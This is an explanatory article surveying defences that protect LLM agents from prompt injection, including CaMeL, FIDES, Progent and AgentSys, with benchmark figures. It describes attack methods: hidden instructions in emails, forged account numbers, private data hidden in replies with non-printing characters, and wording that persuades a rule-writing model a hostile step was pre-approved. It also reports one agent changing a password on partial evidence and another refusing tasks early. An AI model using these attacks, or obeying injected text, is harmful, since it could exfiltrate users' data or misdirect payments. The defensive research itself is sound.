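*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that place fixed limits on an agent. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

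| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its tool calls before reading outside text | Change details, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a narrow answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
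| Dual model | A model without tools reads the untrusted text, and the main model handles its answers without seeing them | Put false content in an answer |
| Code, then execute | The main model writes a whole program before any untrusted text arrives | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, such as a database search |

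Context minimisation deals with hostile text in the user's prompt, which the user may have pasted from a website. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend building agents that can do less.

### One email task in CaMeL

CaMeL, which AgentDojo's lead author Debenedetti and others published in 2025, follows the code-then-execute pattern. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes CaMeL's three main parts: a planner model that reads only trusted text, a quarantined model with no tools, and an interpreter, ordinary software that runs the planner's program.

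Suppose the user asks the office assistant to find the delivery date in the printing firm's latest email and send it to Dana Reyes. The email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the client list to an outside address. CaMeL would handle the task like this:

1. The planner reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the date, looks up Dana Reyes's address and sends her the date.
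2. The interpreter fetches the email and attaches tags, called capabilities, that record where it came from and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a date. The hidden instruction might influence this model, but the model can't call a tool.
4. The interpreter stores the answer as a variable, with tags carried over from the email. The planner never sees it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that checks the tool, its arguments and their tags. Here the policy could check that the address came from the address book and that Dana may read the email's contents.

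The client list is safe because the program never fetches it. The policy matters more when an attack changes the data rather than the program's steps. If the user had asked the assistant to send a contract to the address given in the email, an attacker could supply the address without altering the program.

CaMeL depends on these policies to block attacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on one model without policy checks, and 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

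The loss was much smaller in CaMeL's original tests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that, with OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. Its creators also found that it could leak information indirectly, for example when an attacker can see whether the program stopped with an error.

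Another drawback of writing the program first is that the planner has to know what each tool's output will look like, whereas an ordinary agent can run the tool and see. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, reports that getting reasonable utility required adding full descriptions of the output formats. These descriptions only have to be written once for each set of tools, but a test that omits them would make CaMeL look worse than it is.

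### Tracking labels as the agent works

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the agent plan as it goes. The harness gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read the data. Anything derived from several pieces is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all of them may read it. If the user and Dana may read one email, and the user and the accountant may read another, only the user may read a summary of both.

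Two rules then apply to tool calls. A consequential action, such as a payment, must come from trusted data, and a message can go out only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, uses similar labels.

These rules would stop an ordinary agent from doing a lot of useful work, because one untrusted email in the context window makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the model only the variables' names. If the model needs information from the contents, it can query a quarantined model and restrict the possible answers.

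Suppose the user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model reads the emails and gives the planner only a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the meeting details into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading them. A hostile email could create a false meeting, but it can't use the yes-or-no answer to instruct the planner to send the client list.

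Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but without the restricted answers. The last column is a simple average of the four applications.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 152 | 84% |
| FIDES, no rules | 21 | 61% |
| Ordinary agent, rules enforced | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 0 | 50% |

With the stronger o1 model and the rules enforced, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. The counts of zero successful attacks exclude a few cases that AgentDojo counted as successful but the rules permitted, such as posting a message without a link. The labels were also unusually good because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it. A company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

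In one task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It saw a large payment, judged it suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's untrusted description. This broke no rule because the amount and date were trusted, and the rules checked the source of the data but not whether the agent had looked at enough of it.

### Permission rules

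*Progent* (2025) describes a simpler system that checks only tool calls, so a developer can add it to an existing agent. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids matching calls. Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. The office assistant's rules might let it read the mailbox and pay up to £500 to listed accounts.

The right permissions vary with the task, so Progent has a language model write the rules, which it can update at each step. Ordinary code enforces them. In Progent's own tests on AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. But Progent doesn't track where an argument came from. Without a list of approved accounts, it would treat an account number from a forged invoice the same as one the user had typed.

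### Isolated workers

*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that an instruction in the context window stays there and can take effect at any later step. In tasks with four tool calls, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 61% of the time when the hostile text arrived in the first result and 15% when it arrived in the second.

In AgentSys, the main agent never reads a tool's raw output. When it calls a tool, it specifies which fields to return, such as a sender's name and a delivery date. A short-lived worker agent reads the output and returns those fields. If the worker proposes a call with side effects, another model compares the call with the user's request, without seeing the tool's output. If that model rejects the call, a sanitiser removes anything that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again, up to a limit.

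The researchers compared AgentSys with other defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 63.5% | 48.3% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 30.0% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 7.2% | 63.4% | 47.0% |
| AgentSys | 0.8% | 64.4% | 52.9% |

CaMeL did much worse here than with o3, probably because writing a correct program in advance is hard for a small model. AgentSys didn't reduce utility, and Wen and colleagues think a shorter context window helps the main agent stay on task.

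AgentSys combines structural limits with detection, since its checking model and sanitiser both judge content. With isolation alone, the attack success rate was 2.2% and utility was 56.1%, so isolation provides most of the security and the two models mainly restore utility.

An automated attacker that revised its text after each failure raised the attack success rate to 2.1% overall and 6.9% in banking. One weak point is that the main agent checks only that the worker's answer is valid JSON (a standard format for structured data), not that it contains only the requested fields. The researchers' handmade attack told the worker to add an extra field. A stricter check would be easy to write.

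### The case for fixed limits

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue that only a component outside the model can guarantee that an agent won't take a forbidden action. The model has to judge who wrote each piece of text from its wording and formatting, which an attacker can imitate. Training may improve that judgement but can't guarantee that it's correct. A component that knows which channel each piece of text came through, and checks every action before it runs, doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

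The history of web security supports fixed limits. Web developers once tried to filter out malicious database commands that attackers typed into forms. The lasting fix was the parameterised query, which sets the structure of the command before the user's text arrives. Natural language has no grammar that would allow the same separation of commands from text inside a model, so the harness has to enforce it where the agent acts.

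The argument for fixed limits is strongest against an attacker who can keep trying. Attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred. A rule against paying unlisted accounts blocks the payment on every attempt. Adaptive attackers beat most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, but none of the 12 was a fixed rule like this.

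Bhattarai and Vu's impossibility result is modest, however. It establishes that some text has a nonzero chance of fooling any learned filter, but not how hard that text would be to find. Their claim that a correct gate is sufficient is nearly true by definition, because a gate that correctly denies forbidden actions will prevent them. They acknowledge that the difficult part is deciding what to forbid. They also limit the claim to authorisation, since an agent allowed to send email can still send a harmful message.

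They propose that such a system should block under 5% of harmless actions and reduce task success by under 10%, but they don't report testing their own design. CaMeL with o3 met the task-success target, while FIDES with GPT-4o missed it by a wide margin.

In June 2026, researchers at LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools of this type, tested Progent against an adaptive attacker. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which also wrote Progent's rules. The test used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo applications and ran three times. The attack described the hostile action as a routine step with prior approval, to try to get the model writing the rules to permit it.

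| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent held up in a small test that used one weak model and one attack template, written by hand. The softer wording probably made the agent less likely to obey, so the 2.6% may reflect a weak attack more than a strong defence. The office tasks lower every average but don't test Progent, because the undefended agent ignored those attacks too. Progent also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% and used about 15 times as many model calls per task.

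The researchers didn't try an attack that uses only calls the rules already permit. Such attacks, and mistakes that happen without an attacker, are the main reasons to think agents protected only by fixed limits remain fragile.

### Tasks that let a document decide

Some tasks require the agent to act on what it reads. A user might ask the office assistant to follow the instructions in a supplier's file or accept the lowest quote in the mailbox. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 defences in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* and judged that 34 couldn't support such tasks, because those defences treat the user's prompt as the only valid source of instructions.

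They then built a benchmark, AgentPI, with five kinds of task and a matching attack for each. This is how two of the defences, Progent and MELON (which runs each step a second time), did with GPT-4o-mini:

| What the agent has to do | Example of an attack | Result with Progent or MELON |
|---|---|---|
| Use a tool the user named | Make it transfer money instead of checking the balance | Almost never succeeded |
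| Copy a detail from a document | Supply a forged account number | Little better than no defence |
| Choose between two actions, depending on a fact | Invent the fact | Little better than no defence |
| Compare or calculate | Make the highest quote look like the lowest | Little better than no defence |
| Follow a document's instructions | Add a hostile instruction | Almost never succeeded |

In the three middle rows, the agent uses a permitted tool for a harmful purpose, and Progent has no rule to prevent that. Progent's success in the other two rows is less impressive than it looks, because the agent using it completed under 30% of the tasks when there was no attack. That agent also finished faster than the undefended one because it often refused early.

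Designs that write the plan first have the same problem. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that separating the two models is no solution when the untrusted data itself sets out the steps. In *The LLMbda Calculus*'s reruns, CaMeL's planner was asked to follow a file's instructions and worked around this limit by writing a program with a branch for every tool, using the file's contents to select the branch. The planner still never read the file, but the contents determined which tools ran, and an attack succeeded when the policy checks were off. Four independently built systems leave much the same few cases unsolved, which suggests a general limit of tracking where data came from.

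Better structure can close part of the gap. If a developer can list the few actions a document might reasonably call for, the quarantined model can choose from that list. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a system that allows an action with lasting effects only if a complete chain of harmless causes supports it, and reports a better balance of security and utility than existing defences. But when a user tells the agent to follow a file, only the user knows how much authority they meant to give it, so the agent can show them the consequential steps before taking any.

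### False content in a permitted field

If the user asks CaMeL to pay the printing firm's latest invoice and that invoice is forged, the quarantined model will accurately copy the account number from it. A policy requiring the number to come from a trusted source would stop the payment, but it would also delay payments to a genuine new account.

Limiting a field to a date or a yes-or-no answer reduces the danger, because the value can be false but can't contain an instruction. A text field can contain almost anything, and Wen and colleagues give the example of a name field in which an attacker has added a command after the name. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that replies to an attacker's email and hides private information in the reply using non-printing characters. The plan allows the reply, and a user who checks the draft could easily miss the hidden text.

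Rules about the agent's actions also don't stop a false summary from leading the user to do something harmful. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this problem from the system's aims.

Detection can catch some of these attacks. Ordinary code can find non-printing characters or detect a changed account number, but only an independent source can confirm that the new number is right.

### Surroundings built to trap an agent

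An attacker can also build false surroundings for an agent without giving it any instructions. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in two ways in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* In one test, agents used ten retrieved passages, some of them false, to judge whether claims were true. In the other, agents followed citations through a real network of 9,878 academic papers, to which the researchers had added fake papers that cited one another in circles. An agent could use up its ten permitted tool calls following one of these circles without accepting a false claim.

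| Model | Wrong verdicts, half the passages false | Runs that entered a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 55.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.2% | 96.1% |

Without the attacks, the models gave wrong verdicts 5–15% of the time and never entered a trap. Llama's low trap rate is misleading because Llama followed citations in only eight runs and entered the trap in seven of them.

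Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting false content and resisting traps are independent abilities. Their main results don't support this very well, because if Llama is excluded, Claude did best on both tests and Qwen did worst on both. Still, the two attacks work differently, so a defence against one may not help with the other. All five models are old, and newer ones may do better.

Permission rules would stop neither attack, because every call is a permitted search. Ordinary code can help with the circling by recording which papers the agent has visited and ending a search that keeps returning to them. If the trap kept producing new pages, a cap on the number of calls would at least limit the waste.

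False passages are harder to deal with. Making one passage in ten false was enough for the agents to give wrong verdicts 40% of the time. False passages in a plain news style misled the agents more than formal or gossipy ones, so a detector that looks for suspicious wording would probably miss them. The agent needs a source independent of the false passages, or permission to report that it can't tell.

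### Memory that the harness assumes is clean

CaMeL's planner never reads an email directly. But if the harness adds the assistant's saved notes to the planner's instructions, text saved from a hostile email in March can reach the planner in June. The separation between the two models doesn't stop this text, because it arrives as part of the planner's trusted instructions.

Wang and colleagues found that most research treats the stored documents an agent retrieves as trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) states the usual assumption for agents that track labels, that the user, the planner's model and the tools' software are trustworthy. A user can accidentally break that assumption by pasting text from a website. A missing label can also break it if the software treats unlabelled data as trusted, as the deployed version of FIDES reportedly does.

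Better structure closes most of this gap. Bhattarai and Vu want the harness to label everything it writes to memory and, by default, refuse to copy one user's data into shared memory. Louck applies the same idea to actions with a rule that ties what a memory may authorise to its original source. Treating anything unlabelled as untrusted would deal with missing labels.

### A trusted request that is unclear

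If the user asks the assistant to send Dana the contract and it picks the wrong Dana, every structural check can pass, because the request came from the user, the address came from the address book, and the assistant is allowed to send email. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a model can misread the user's intentions even when all the data is trusted.

Planning in advance can make the mistake more likely, because CaMeL's planner writes its program before anyone looks in the address book. Unless the program checks for a second match, it may take the first. Agents in UnderSpecBench often guessed when the target was vague, so the harness should do this check.

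An agent can find out which Dana the user means only by asking, but fixed limits can reduce the harm from a wrong guess. For example, the system can hold an email for a few minutes so that the user can cancel it.

### Rules written before the work begins

Somebody has to decide what each agent may do, usually before knowing what the task will require. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended in an email. If the email links to a shared document with the booking details, rules written from the request alone won't let the agent open it. Rules loose enough to allow for every such surprise would also let an attacker do more.

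They also show a CaMeL-style script for the task. It searches the mailbox for Bob and assumes that the email it finds is from the right person. Nobody tested that assumption, because a model wrote the script for this one request only.

Letting a model update the rules while the agent works, as Progent does, makes the agent more flexible, but attackers can then try to manipulate the model into changing the rules for them. The LaunchSafe attack failed to do this, though a stronger attacker might succeed. The agent could instead ask the user for each new permission, but Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands showed that people readily approve such requests.

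Geambasu and colleagues propose that developers, or teams of AI agents, design and test workflows in advance and share them between users. For the Airbnb task, the email program might detect a recommendation and show a booking button, but only for trusted sites. The user would choose the email, so the agent wouldn't need to search a mailbox containing strangers' messages. At worst, a hostile email could produce a misleading button, which is much easier to recover from than a stolen inbox.

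This is still a proposal. It depends on many users wanting similar things, because careful testing would cost too much for a single request. It also depends on automated testers finding the attacks that real attackers would think of. When a request has no tested workflow, the user would have to wait for one or let the agent improvise.
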